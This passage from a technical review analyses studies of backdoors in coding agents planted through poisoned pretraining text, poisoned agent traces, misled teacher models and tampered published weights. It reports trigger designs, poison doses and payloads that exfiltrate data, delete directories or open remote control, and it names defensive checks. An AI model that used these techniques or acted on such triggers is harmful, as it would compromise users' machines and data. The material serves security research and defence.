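| Planted string, 1.7B | 1.1% (0.0%) | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
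| Planted string, 4B | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

The payload's frequency rises most during supervised fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data contained no poisoned examples. Before fine-tuning teaches the model to answer requests with shell commands, it usually writes something else, even if it has learned the trigger. However, in one of the three 4B runs with the natural trigger, the payload already appeared on 85 percent of prompts after pretraining.

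A team could therefore test a downloaded base model, find nothing, and then make the backdoor emerge by fine-tuning on its own clean data. The later training stages, which never included the trigger, did little to suppress the backdoor.

Capability tests didn't reveal the backdoor either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5 percent on five standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3 percent. After the last training stage, the poisoned models chose the right first word of the command on shell tasks 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the clean model.

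### One try and thirty-two tries

The two figures in each cell answer different questions, and the gap between them is informative. If all prompts were equally likely to produce the payload, the single-try figure of 1.8 percent for the planted string at 4B would imply a 32-try figure of about 44 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 0.44

If all the prompts were equally likely to produce the payload, a single-try rate of 1.8 percent would mean that about 44 percent of them produced it at least once in 32 tries. The measured figure was 10.5 percent, so the prompts evidently differ a great deal. Roughly nine in ten never produced the payload in 32 tries, and the rest produced it in about 17 percent of tries (1.8 divided by 10.5). For the natural path, a single-try rate of 50.9 percent would put the 32-try figure at practically 100 percent if the prompts were alike. The measured figure was 92.7 percent,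 so about 7 percent of the prompts never produced the payload, and the others produced it a little over half the time.

The risk in a single task is about 51 percent for the path and 2 percent for the string. Hu and colleagues use the 32-try figure to represent many encounters with the trigger, but their tries all repeat the same prompt, while developers give an agent different tasks. A 2 percent backdoor is unreliable against one chosen victim, but it is adequate against a busy repository where many tasks will read the planted string. If those tasks resemble the ones in the test, the chance of at least one payload is 44 percent over 32 different tasks and 84 percent over 100.

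The averages also hide large differences between training runs. Across the three seeds at 4B, the single-try figure ranged from 0.2 to 4.0 percent for the planted string and from 37 to 62 percent for the path. An attacker who publishes poisoned text gets one training run and can't choose its seed.

### A path in the request, a string in the context

The natural trigger worked about nine times as often as the planted one (92.7 versus 10.5 percent), but some of that gap probably comes from the tasks, which the experiment didn't hold constant. The path appeared in the user's own request for a set-up job, such as preparing a group of servers from a configuration file, and downloading and running an installation script is a fairly normal response to such a request. The planted string appeared in a short block of context appended to an unrelated shell task, and the researchers had removed any task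 that asked for a download or an installation. The model therefore had to abandon a job such as checking file dates in order to run an installer.

The false-trigger rate for the path is also uncertain. The poisoned models almost never produced the payload on ordinary shell tasks, with or without a neutral context block, but Hu and colleagues report no test with set-up requests that named another company's path. Those requests are the most likely to set the backdoor off by mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how precisely the rule is tied to the company's name. Comparison with the clean models doesn't help, because a model that has never seen the attacker's address cannot produce it.

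The rule extended to paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the 4B models scored 92.0 percent on new paths and 92.2 percent on paths from those documents. The attacker therefore only needs the company's name to appear somewhere in a path, which is close to certain on that company's own machines. A defender can't remove such paths from the agent's input without making the agent useless for ordinary work.

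The experiment did not test either trigger in a live tool result. Each test was a single turn in which the model read one prompt and wrote up to 256 tokens, and a program searched the output for the payload. A second language model judged that 98.5 percent of the sampled payloads for the path trigger and 93.7 percent for the string trigger would have worked if pasted into a shell. The log and ticket excerpts were the closest thing to tool output, and they contained the weaker of the two triggers. The evidence that poisoned pretraining data can make an agent respond to something its tools return is therefore weak.

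### Two hundred and fifty documents

Planting the full dose of about 500,000 documents would take nearly 13 million comments on pages that accept them, by the estimate for web comments. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an attacker could succeed with far fewer documents. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of data proportional to its size, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

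One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to backdoor a model of any size, but 250 worked at every size. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 already meant visible damage, and the backdoored models ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20, so its success seemed to depend on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data.

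The number of documents an attacker would need depends greatly on whether this holds for agents. Poisoning 0.1 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take about 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the corpus, the same 500,000 would be enough, which is only 0.001 percent of such a corpus.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller counts, with one training run for each. The table shows their results for the planted string in the finished agent, again measured as at least one success in 32 tries. In these runs, the 0.6B and 1.7B models were trained on smaller corpora, of 15 and 40 billion tokens.

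| Poisoned documents | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the natural path, the shell-command backdoor had a 0 percent success rate with 250 documents at all three model sizes, and with 2,500 documents at the two sizes tested. For gibberish output, 250 documents had been enough.

Part of the difference is length. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, about as many as 2,500 of the shorter documents. Even at that dose, the highest figure was 1.4 percent. The rest of the difference probably lies in what the backdoor has to do. Any gibberish counts as success, and Souly and colleagues could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. By contrast, the model has to produce a shell payload exactly, in a format that never appeared in the poisoned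 documents, after three further stages of training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive realistic later training or whether they can be planted in agents, leaving both questions to future work. Anthropic, which took part in the study, wrote in its own account that attackers had been limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

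The row for 50,000 documents fits neither a constant-count rule, under which results would be similar at every size, nor steady growth with size. The 1.7B figure is also surprisingly high, since a model of the same size with ten times as much poison averaged 4.0 percent in the main experiment, and its best seed reached 9.4. Either the smaller corpus helped the attacker, or chance differences between runs are large enough to hide the effect of the dose. With one run per cell, there's no way to tell which, and the number of documents a working agent backdoor needs is uncertain by a factor of at least ten.

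### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

In the main experiment, success rose with model size for both triggers. With the path trigger, the single-try success rate rose from 0.7 to 10.9 to 50.9 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training, and they expect frontier models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable.

The experiment covered only three model sizes, and the number of training tokens per parameter varied with size. All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, or about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Developers normally train larger models on more data, which dilutes a fixed amount of poison. The finished agents also received far less fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than a commercial coding model. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and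 fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality text, and its effect on poison is unknown.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with text that favoured one company over a rival, then measured how much more each model favoured that company than a clean model did. At a dose of 0.1 percent, the shift after pretraining was about 19 points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest kept 7.4 points and the largest only 2.6. In the largest model, poison without conversation labels such as "User" and "Assistant" lost its effect completely, while labelled poison kept a little. This seems to conflict with the finding that plain prose works best, although the unlabelled text still consisted of questions and answers and didn't state a rule.

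The two results may be compatible. A general preference can affect any answer, so ordinary fine-tuning constantly acts on it, while a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. Souly and colleagues note that the *Sleeper Agents* study by Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors persist better in larger models, but those backdoors were inserted by fine-tuning. There is some reason to think that size helps a triggered rule survive, but no basis for estimating how large the effect would be in a model a hundred times larger. For the natural path, the 32-try figure at 4B is already so near its maximum that it could hardly show further growth.

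### Searching the corpus

Few people who choose a coding model can inspect its pretraining data, because most developers don't publish it. Even when the corpus is open, or the developer does the checking, poisoned documents are hard to recognise individually. A poisoned commit message that mentions an installation step looks like thousands of others, and the natural trigger adds no strange characters.

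The documents do share a payload, since each one teaches the same command with the same download address. A search that collects every download-and-run command in the corpus and groups them by address would therefore show the attacker's address among the most common. Popular software installers would also rank high, so someone would have to check who owns each address. An attacker could spread the poison over many addresses, but fewer documents would then teach each rule.

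In Hu and colleagues' 4B model, cutting the poison from about 500,000 documents to 50,000 reduced the 32-try figure for the planted string from 20.0 to 0.8 percent, so a filter that missed a tenth of the poison would still have removed most of the risk in that run. This is more encouraging than their argument that a filter would need to catch nearly everything because so little poison is enough. They didn't test intermediate doses for the path, where the attack succeeds more often.

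Graf and colleagues recommend treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to find text that strangers have added. They also tested having a language model rewrite web text before training, as some developers now do. Rewriting removed the signal from unnatural poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. Rewriting would probably remove a rare trigger string, but it might preserve a plain statement that a certain directory needs a certain installer, if the model copied the installer's address correctly.

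A search for a suspected trigger can also miss a real backdoor. Souly and colleagues point to a method that teaches a model to respond to a specific prompt using training documents that never contain that prompt.

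## Checking the fine-tuning data: backdoors planted in agent traces

An attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data can show the model the exact tool call to make. The poison is also added after most of the training that could weaken the effect of poisoned web text. Much of this fine-tuning data consists of agent traces, which developers often collect automatically.

### How developers collect traces

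A trace shows a model what to do after each tool result, which ordinary web text rarely does. Writing such demonstrations by hand is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a strong model (the teacher) carry out tasks, then fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model (the student) on the resulting traces. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) attacks this process at several points.

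The researchers collected traces in two ways. For customer service, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as a shop's agent while GPT-4o played the customer. They ran each of 500 tasks ten times and kept only the successful runs, leaving 4,000 training examples. For web browsing, they followed NNetNav, a published method in which the teacher starts without a task. Hundreds of copies of a Llama model, each with a different personality, explore websites. Every four steps, another copy reads a summary of the explorer's actions and writes a goal that would explain them. Another copy then scores whether the steps make sense for that goal, and only high-scoring traces enter the dataset.

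For software engineering, the teacher usually tries to fix a bug in a copy of a repository, and the project's tests show whether it succeeded. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) takes its traces from SWE-smith, a public collection, and uses those that resolved the issue as ordinary training data.

Many people can affect a trace. The owner of a website, tool or repository controls what the teacher reads there. Whoever supplied the teacher's weights influences what it does. The team that collects the traces can edit them, and so can anyone who later republishes the dataset or contributes to it.

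### Poisoning the dataset directly

Boisvert and colleagues tested attackers who supply poisoned traces, supply a base model that already has a backdoor, or control part of the environment where the teacher works. The main payload in all three cases was a tool call that sends the user's personal details or current goal to the attacker's server. They define attack success as the share of tasks in which the agent makes that call. The test tasks came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and WebArena, which simulates websites.

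In the customer-service traces, the trigger was a routine-looking privacy notice in the customer record that a lookup tool returned. In the web traces, it was an invisible passage about accessibility. Neither text contained an instruction. The researchers duplicated some of the web examples, added the trigger to the copies and replaced the action with the payload, so the training data included the same page with and without the trigger.

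The table shows how many poisoned examples the attack needed for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| Customer service | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Customer service | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| Web browsing | 225 | 0.5% | just above 0% |
| Web browsing | 454 | 1% | 99% |

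A rise from 1 to 97 percent with 20 extra examples is steep, and another training run might put the threshold somewhere else. The poison rate alone is also a poor guide. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin report in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a summary for general readers, that poisoning 2 percent of the traces gave more than 80 percent success. In the revised paper, poisoning 2 percent of the customer-service data had almost no effect, while 1 percent of the much larger web dataset was ample. The two datasets also count examples differently, since a web example is a single page with the action that followed, and a customer-service example is a whole conversation.

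With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 47 percent of the time on the smallest model, which had 3 billion parameters, and over 99 percent of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The larger models also applied the rule to a wider range of tasks. After training on poisoned shop conversations at the 5 percent rate, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82 percent of airline tasks, compared with 1 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. A backdoor learned from one set of projects may therefore work in others, at least in larger models.

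The wording of the trigger also affected how often it worked. At a 5 percent poison rate, a natural passage of 100 tokens worked 98 percent of the time, but a string of random identifiers of the same length worked only 8 percent. Raising the rate to 25 percent brought the random string up to 59 percent but made the agent much worse at its real tasks. Searching a dataset for strange strings therefore targets the kind of trigger that was harder to plant.

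Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the poisoned agents did their normal work as well as clean ones, though all three poisoned versions of the 7-billion-parameter customer-service model scored slightly lower than the clean version. The model completed 23 percent of tasks before fine-tuning, 42 percent after training on clean traces, and 35 to 39 percent after training on poisoned ones. The differences between the clean and poisoned versions are close to the margin of error. A developer who has only the poisoned dataset can't make that comparison, and sees only a large improvement over the original model.

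For the attack on the base model, the researchers fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean data. Attack success stayed above 90 percent for customer service and at 100 percent for web browsing. The customer-service test was a gentle attempt at removal, because the clean data included only 70 airline examples alongside general tool-use examples, and the learning rate in the full fine-tuning was a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor. The web result is stronger evidence that the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning, because the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data.

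### Misleading the teacher

An attacker who can't touch the dataset or the model can still control a page or tool that the teacher uses. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning, and it turns a prompt injection into training data:

1. The attacker places an instruction where the teacher will read it. In the web experiment, an invisible element told AI agents to register their goal at a certain address before continuing. In the customer-service experiment, the output of a compliance-logging tool asked for the customer's details.
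2. The teacher mistakes the instruction for a genuine requirement and makes the call. It then returns to its task and finishes it.
3. The collection program saves the run. The filter finds a completed task and keeps the trace as a good demonstration.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on it. The student learns to make the same call after reading the same text.

In symbols, the attacker replaces an ordinary observation o with

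o† = (o, t, j)

where t is the trigger and j is the injected instruction. The teacher responds with the malicious action a†, and the pair (o†, a†) enters the dataset. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of a† after o†. The clean traces contain neither t nor j, and they teach the student to behave normally everywhere else.

A prompt injection usually does its harm in a single session, and deleting the injected text stops it. An attacker who plants a backdoor in agent traces can delete the malicious page once the traces have been collected, because fine-tuning on them puts the backdoor in the student model's weights and every copy of them.

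Poisoned traces made up 200 of 4,000 customer-service examples and 1,242 of 54,000 web examples. After fine-tuning, the student models carried out the payload in 100 percent of customer-service tasks and 92 percent of web tasks. Their success at normal tasks also rose, from 23 to 44 percent in customer service and from 0.6 to 16 percent on the web.

The test inserted the teacher's injection text, including its instruction, into the student's input. Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from a backdoor whose trigger is only a cue. Before fine-tuning, the student already obeyed the same text in 17 percent of customer-service tasks and 41 percent of web tasks, and it obeyed much more often after fine-tuning on the poisoned traces.

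The comparison doesn't include a student fine-tuned on clean traces. Such a student would also be better at making tool calls, and might obey the injection more often for that reason alone. The result also doesn't show whether t would work without j, or whether the student became more obedient to other injections. Whether t works alone matters more to a defender, because an instruction filter would then have nothing to detect.

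### Why filtering for success keeps the bad step

The number of poisoned traces that reach the dataset can be estimated as

n = N × v × m × k

N is the number of runs the teacher makes, v is the share of runs in which it reads the attacker's text, m is the share of those in which it follows the text, and k is the share of the resulting traces that pass the filter. The customer-service data came from 5,000 runs, 80 percent of which passed. If the teacher read the text in 5 percent of runs and followed it in half of those, n would be 5,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 100, about the number that was enough when the researchers poisoned the data directly.

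Filtering for success affects only k. A call that copies data to another server doesn't change whether the customer's order is correct or the project's tests pass, so poisoned and clean traces pass at the same rate and the poisoned share doesn't change. The web filter is also weak because it writes the goal afterward to fit what the agent did, so a step presented as required registration may look like a sensible part of the task.

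The filter does work against payloads that spoil the task. Boisvert and colleagues also trained a model to go to the attacker's website when it saw the trigger. It did so 69 percent of the time but completed only 5 percent of its tasks. A teacher misled this way would fail most of its runs, and the filter would remove those runs. To get past the filter, an attacker therefore needs an interleaving payload, which leaves the work intact.

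Reinforcement learning that scores only the outcome can also miss a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues report that such training, using GRPO, improved ordinary task success without removing the backdoor.

A teacher that rarely obeys injections is a better defence than the filter. If m were 1 percent, n would be at most 40, even if every run encountered the attacker's text. Directly poisoning 40 examples had no effect. But a larger collection would raise n, and this threshold comes from one model and one kind of task.

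### From shops and websites to repositories

The basic mechanism should carry over to coding. A repository search, like a customer lookup, returns text written by strangers. Training still teaches the model to imitate the agent's next turn, and a project's tests also check the final result. Syros and colleagues used poisoned coding traces that pair a trigger in a tool result with the extra command and the reasoning that leads to it.

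The numbers carry over less well to coding agents. The benchmark agents had a ready-made tool for sending data to an outside address, whereas a coding agent has to write a shell command, though it can do so in almost any environment. Coding tasks also tend to be longer, so the attacker may need a different number of poisoned examples. Coding teachers often work on a fixed copy of a repository without access to the live web, so the attacker's text must already be in the project when it is copied. A widely used library would suit the attacker because the same file could mislead the teacher during data collection and later trigger the backdoor in a customer's project.

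Zhan and colleagues have come closest to testing poisoned software-engineering traces. They built 2,345 pairs of examples from SWE-smith, with identical contexts in each pair except for a short code comment in one. The agent's next action uploaded a file of credentials if the comment was present and continued as normal otherwise. After training on these pairs, models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters each wrote the upload command in 100 of 100 test contexts that contained the comment. The tests checked only whether the models wrote the command, without running it.

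This shows that fine-tuning on coding traces can teach a model to run a shell command when triggered. It doesn't show how few malicious traces would be enough, since half the training examples were malicious. The backdoor also made the strongest model worse at coding. The original 30-billion-parameter model resolved 34 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a standard test set, and the backdoored version resolved 7 percent, a drop that anyone comparing the two would have noticed.

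In the same study, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on clean coding traces, and attack success fell to 8, 20 and 7 percent. Reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed these rates. When the attacker gave the 7-billion-parameter model an extra round of training before release to make the backdoor last, attack success was still 74 percent after the same clean fine-tuning. The contrast with the 90 percent or more that survived in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments could come from the different triggers, the amount of poison or the amount of clean training, but no experiment has separated these possible causes.

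Nobody appears to have carried out the full attack on coding agents, in which a poisoned repository misleads a teacher and the teacher's traces backdoor a student. There is evidence that coding teachers can be misled. Yang and colleagues built a program that automatically hides harmful code in repositories, and report a success rate above 60 percent. They tested 384 such repositories on 12 models in 4 harnesses, and even the commercial agents failed to defend against them. But when an agent runs a test suite that hides harmful code, the trace shows an innocent-looking command, and a student that imitates it learns only to run the tests. The student acquires a backdoor only if the teacher itself takes a harmful action that the student can copy.

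An attacker could also plant a backdoor through the task environments used for reinforcement learning. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted triggered actions by changing how a simulator behaved, without altering the rewards. Their agents included robots but not language models, so the result applies to coding agents only by analogy. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes effective defences against poisoning through the environment as an open problem.

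### Questions to ask about a trace dataset

A buyer can't expect to read every trace, but can ask how the seller produced them. A developer who collects traces should be able to answer the same question.

- **Which model was the teacher, and where did its weights come from?** *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) describes how a student can inherit a backdoor when a compromised teacher guides its training, even if the training data contains very few triggers and no malicious labels supplied by the attacker.

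- **What could the teacher read, and who could write to it?** The answer should identify the exact version of each repository and list any live pages or outside tools. It should also say how many traces came from each source. Software-engineering datasets often build many tasks from one project, so a single poisoned file could supply the hundred or so examples that an attacker needs.

- **What happened to runs in which the teacher tried something forbidden?** Blocking network access during collection protects the seller's data, but the attempted command is still in the trace. If the task succeeded anyway and the trace went into the dataset, the student will learn to make the attempt.

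- **Did anyone check the individual commands?** A useful check lists every command that contacts an outside address, reads credentials or deletes files, and asks whether the task required it. The off-the-shelf content filters that Boisvert and colleagues tried missed too many poisoned traces to replace such a check.

- **Does the dataset include complete tool results?** A suspicious command is easier to explain with the text that preceded it. Complete results also let a developer search for pairs of nearly identical contexts followed by different actions, which is how both research teams built some of their poison. Repeated runs of one task will produce harmless pairs as well, so the search has to look at what differs in the input.

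- **Can the seller show that nobody changed the traces after collection?** Checksums made at the time would reveal later edits, although they can't reveal that the teacher was misled.

Traces that look clean can still pass on unsafe behavior. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a teacher model a habit of deleting things, had it perform safe tasks, and removed every trace that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the remaining traces still destroyed something in 34 percent of test episodes, compared with 6 percent for the original model. A similar experiment with overly permissive file permissions had a smaller effect on TerminalBench, a more realistic set of shell tasks, at 8 percent against 0. Those habits needed no trigger, so ordinary testing could find them. A buyer should test a student trained on the traces as well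 as inspect the traces.

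## Checking a downloaded model: backdoors in published weights

Buyers of a trace dataset can read it, but most people who run an open model download just the finished weights, and only the publisher knows what went into them. A malicious publisher can train the backdoor directly, measure how often it works, and start again if the result is poor, without having to get text past a web filter or mislead a teacher model.

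After publishing a model, an attacker can't control who downloads it, which harness it runs in or which projects it reads. Syros and colleagues, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, designed their attack around these limits. They point out that anyone can connect their own model to Claude Code or Codex CLI and record every prompt and tool definition the program sends, so little about a harness is hidden from an attacker.

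Connecting a downloaded model to a coding agent is easy. Vaughan (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, writes that Codex CLI has built-in support for Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run models on the user's own machine, and that its configuration file can point to any other service with the same interface. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, note that many users download a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or a merger of several models from a public site such as Hugging Face, instead of the original developer's release. Whoever made that version could have changed the weights.

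### Matched examples with and without the trigger

Syros and colleagues ran the closest test of this threat. They planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two Alibaba models small enough to run on ordinary hardware, which makes them attractive to developers who want a local agent. A much larger Qwen model first solved about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code. The researchers then made poisoned versions of some of the resulting traces by inserting a made-up word into a tool result and adding the payload to the model's next turn.

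They tried three payloads. The first deletes the working directory, which ends the task. The second changes the user's shell settings so that the machine sends every later command to the attacker, and the third lets the attacker connect to the machine and control it. The agent can finish its work normally after the second or third.

A model trained only on poisoned traces might tie the payload to something other than the trigger that those traces have in common, such as a certain kind of tool result, and then run it when no trigger is present. To prevent this, the researchers paired each poisoned trace with a clean one. The clean trace is identical up to the tool result, except that it lacks the trigger word, and then continues with the normal work. Since only the trigger word can explain why the next turns differ, the model learns to respond to it.

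None of the reported experiments leaves out the matched traces, so the traces' exact contribution is unknown. The backdoors rarely fired without the trigger, which is consistent with the explanation.

Each poisoned trace is paired with a matched one, so poisoned traces make up only 25 percent of the training data at the study's 50 percent poison rate, and about 17 percent at its 25 percent rate. Either share would be conspicuous to a customer who inspected the dataset, but here the attacker does the training, so nobody else has to see the data.

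### Success on unfamiliar repositories

The researchers tested the models on five real open-source projects not used in training. For each project, they chose an ordinary task that would lead the agent to the trigger, such as summarising the README or describing how the tests are organised. The trigger was in a file name, a file's contents or search results. Each model attempted each task in Claude Code 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it. Each attempt had a limit of 30 turns and ten minutes.

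The table shows attack success averaged over the five projects. The denominator for each project is the number of runs in which the agent encountered the trigger.

| Payload | 4B, 25% rate | 4B, 50% rate | 9B, 25% rate | 9B, 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working directory | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leak later shell commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

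Doubling the poison rate raised success substantially for every payload and both models. The larger model was not consistently more vulnerable, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The success rates are somewhat lower when they include runs in which the agent never read the trigger. For the 4B model with the command-leaking payload at the 50 percent poison rate, success falls from 94.8 percent to 85 percent (85 of 100 runs).

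On new tasks from the same collection as the training data, the backdoor succeeded 86 to 100 percent of the time, even at the lower rate. An attacker who tested only on those tasks would have badly overestimated how well the backdoor would work when strangers used the model. A defender who builds a backdoored model for practice and tests it only on familiar tasks could make the same mistake.

Results also varied from project to project. These are the figures for the payload that deletes the working directory:

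| Project | Where the trigger was | 4B, 25% rate | 4B, 50% rate | 9B, 25% rate | 9B, 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad | File name | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| dotenv | File name | 72% | 77% | 16% | 100% |
| isarray | File contents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| cli-spinners | File contents | 0% | 65% | 10% | 90% |
| typer | Search results | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The location of the trigger doesn't explain the differences. The agent read the trigger inside a file in both isarray and cli-spinners, yet at the lower rate isarray almost always set off the backdoor and cli-spinners almost never did. The researchers trained a separate 4B model for each payload, and at the lower rate all three read the trigger in cli-spinners 20 times without producing the payload once. The same models produced it in at least 90 percent of runs on typer. Even someone who knew the trigger word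 could therefore plant it in one repository, see nothing happen and wrongly clear the model.

False triggers occurred in only one of the twelve combinations of model, payload and poison rate. The 9B model with the remote-control payload, trained at the higher poison rate, opened a connection in 5 of 20 trigger-free runs on left-pad. It never did so on the other four projects, and a tester could have noticed this only by running the model on left-pad.

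### Reasoning that mentions the trigger

Both Qwen models write out their reasoning before they act. In the poisoned traces, this reasoning includes a remark about the trigger and the intention to run the payload, and a later remark that the payload has run and the task can continue. Syros and colleagues repeated the training without these remarks, using the command-leaking payload at the 50 percent rate.

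| Training data | 4B, familiar tasks | 4B, new projects | 9B, familiar tasks | 9B, new projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the trigger | 85.9% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 1.6% | 1.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% |

Without the remarks, the backdoor practically disappeared on new projects. The 9B model still ran the payload on most familiar tasks, so it had learned some connection between the poisoned traces and the payload. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that writing the rule down as an explicit step gives the model something general to apply, while without the remarks it picks up on details of the training tasks.

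A defender who keeps full traces can look for the version that works, because it leaves a plain statement of what it is doing in the model's reasoning. This protection may not last. Syros and colleagues cite work by Severi and others in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's output while its reasoning looked entirely innocent. They suggest that similar gradual training could also remove such statements from a coding agent's reasoning, but they didn't test this.

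### Moving between harnesses

The poisoned traces all came from Claude Code. To test whether the backdoor depended on Claude Code, the researchers ran the same models in Pi and Codex CLI without further training. The averages below cover the same five projects at the 50 percent rate, for a payload that lets the task continue. The Claude Code figures differ somewhat from those in the earlier table, apparently because they come from separate runs.

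| Harness | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Pi's shell tool is much like Claude Code's. Codex CLI's tool has a different name and expects the command in a different format, so the model has to translate the payload into a format that doesn't appear in the poisoned traces. Syros and colleagues think this is why the attack succeeds less often there. When the models did attempt the payload in Codex CLI, they nearly always wrote it correctly.

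Individual rates again vary widely around the averages. In Codex CLI, the search task in typer set off the backdoor in 7 percent of the 4B model's runs and in all of the 9B model's runs, while cli-spinners never set it off in either model. Switching harnesses is therefore a poor defence, though it may happen to disable a particular backdoor.

An attacker can also deliberately restrict the backdoor to one harness by making the list of available tools part of the trigger. Syros and colleagues trained models to run the payload only if the context contained the trigger word and the tool list included a tool unique to Claude Code. Their matched examples therefore had to include cases with only the word and cases with only the tool.

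With both present, the attack succeeded 62.8 percent of the time for the 4B model and 95.0 percent for the 9B. When the researchers removed the tool from the list, or ran the models in Pi, the attack never succeeded. The 9B model also ran the payload without the trigger word in 1 to 5 percent of runs, depending on the condition, but the 4B model never did.

A team that screens models in a simplified test harness could remove the tool on which the backdoor depends, and would then see normal behaviour even with the right trigger word in the repository. Syros and colleagues used a simplified harness for most of their tests, cutting Claude Code's roughly 40 tools to a small subset to keep the agents light and comparable. The attacker also takes a risk, because the harness's developer may rename or withdraw the tool, and the attacker can't update weights that people have already downloaded.

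### What the backdoor costs in ordinary performance

Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made both models worse at clean coding tasks. The researchers then briefly applied reinforcement learning on ordinary coding problems. Training a model to copy another model's recorded steps can disturb its existing skills, and practice on its own attempts can repair them. Since the problems don't contain the trigger, this practice doesn't penalise the backdoor. An attacker who runs this stage can also reward the payload directly.

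The table gives the average score on two sets of coding tasks, TerminalBench-Lite and SWE-bench Verified, with attack success for the command-leaking payload.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | not applicable |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
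| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | not applicable |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The backdoor survived the extra training almost unchanged. Syros and colleagues conclude that this training recovers most or all of the lost performance, and that a backdoored model can outperform the original. Their results support this for the 4B model, which ended above its original score on one benchmark and two points below it on the other. But the 9B model barely recovered, and it finished seven points below its original score on SWE-bench Verified.

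Excluding runs that hit the time limit gives a more favourable result for the 9B model. Its TerminalBench-Lite score then rises from 51.3 percent for the original to 57.8 percent for the final backdoored version. But the final version timed out more often, and a developer would experience those runs as failures. Assuming a timed-out run can't score below zero, the averages with and without those runs imply that at least 37 percent of the final version's runs timed out, compared with at least 20 percent of the original's.

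A drop of this size wouldn't necessarily make anyone suspicious. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points, so a disappointing score is normal for a home-made fine-tune. The drop is also far less conspicuous than the fall from 34 to 7 percent in the 30-billion-parameter model that Zhan and colleagues backdoored. A malicious publisher also chooses which results to advertise, and for the 4B model would choose the terminal benchmark.

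### Rewriting a few neurons

Zeng and colleagues, also at Microsoft, showed that an attacker can add a backdoor without retraining the model on poisoned traces. Their method, Lazarus, rewrites fewer than ten neurons in the last layer of a finished model. They report that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea in February 2026 and that they spent the following months developing and testing it.

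By the time the text reaches the last layer, the earlier layers have condensed everything the model has read into a list of numbers, h. Each neuron in the layer has three lists of weights of its own, g, u and d. It computes an activation and adds a multiple of d to the model's running result:

activation = silu(g · h) × (u · h)

added to the result = activation × d

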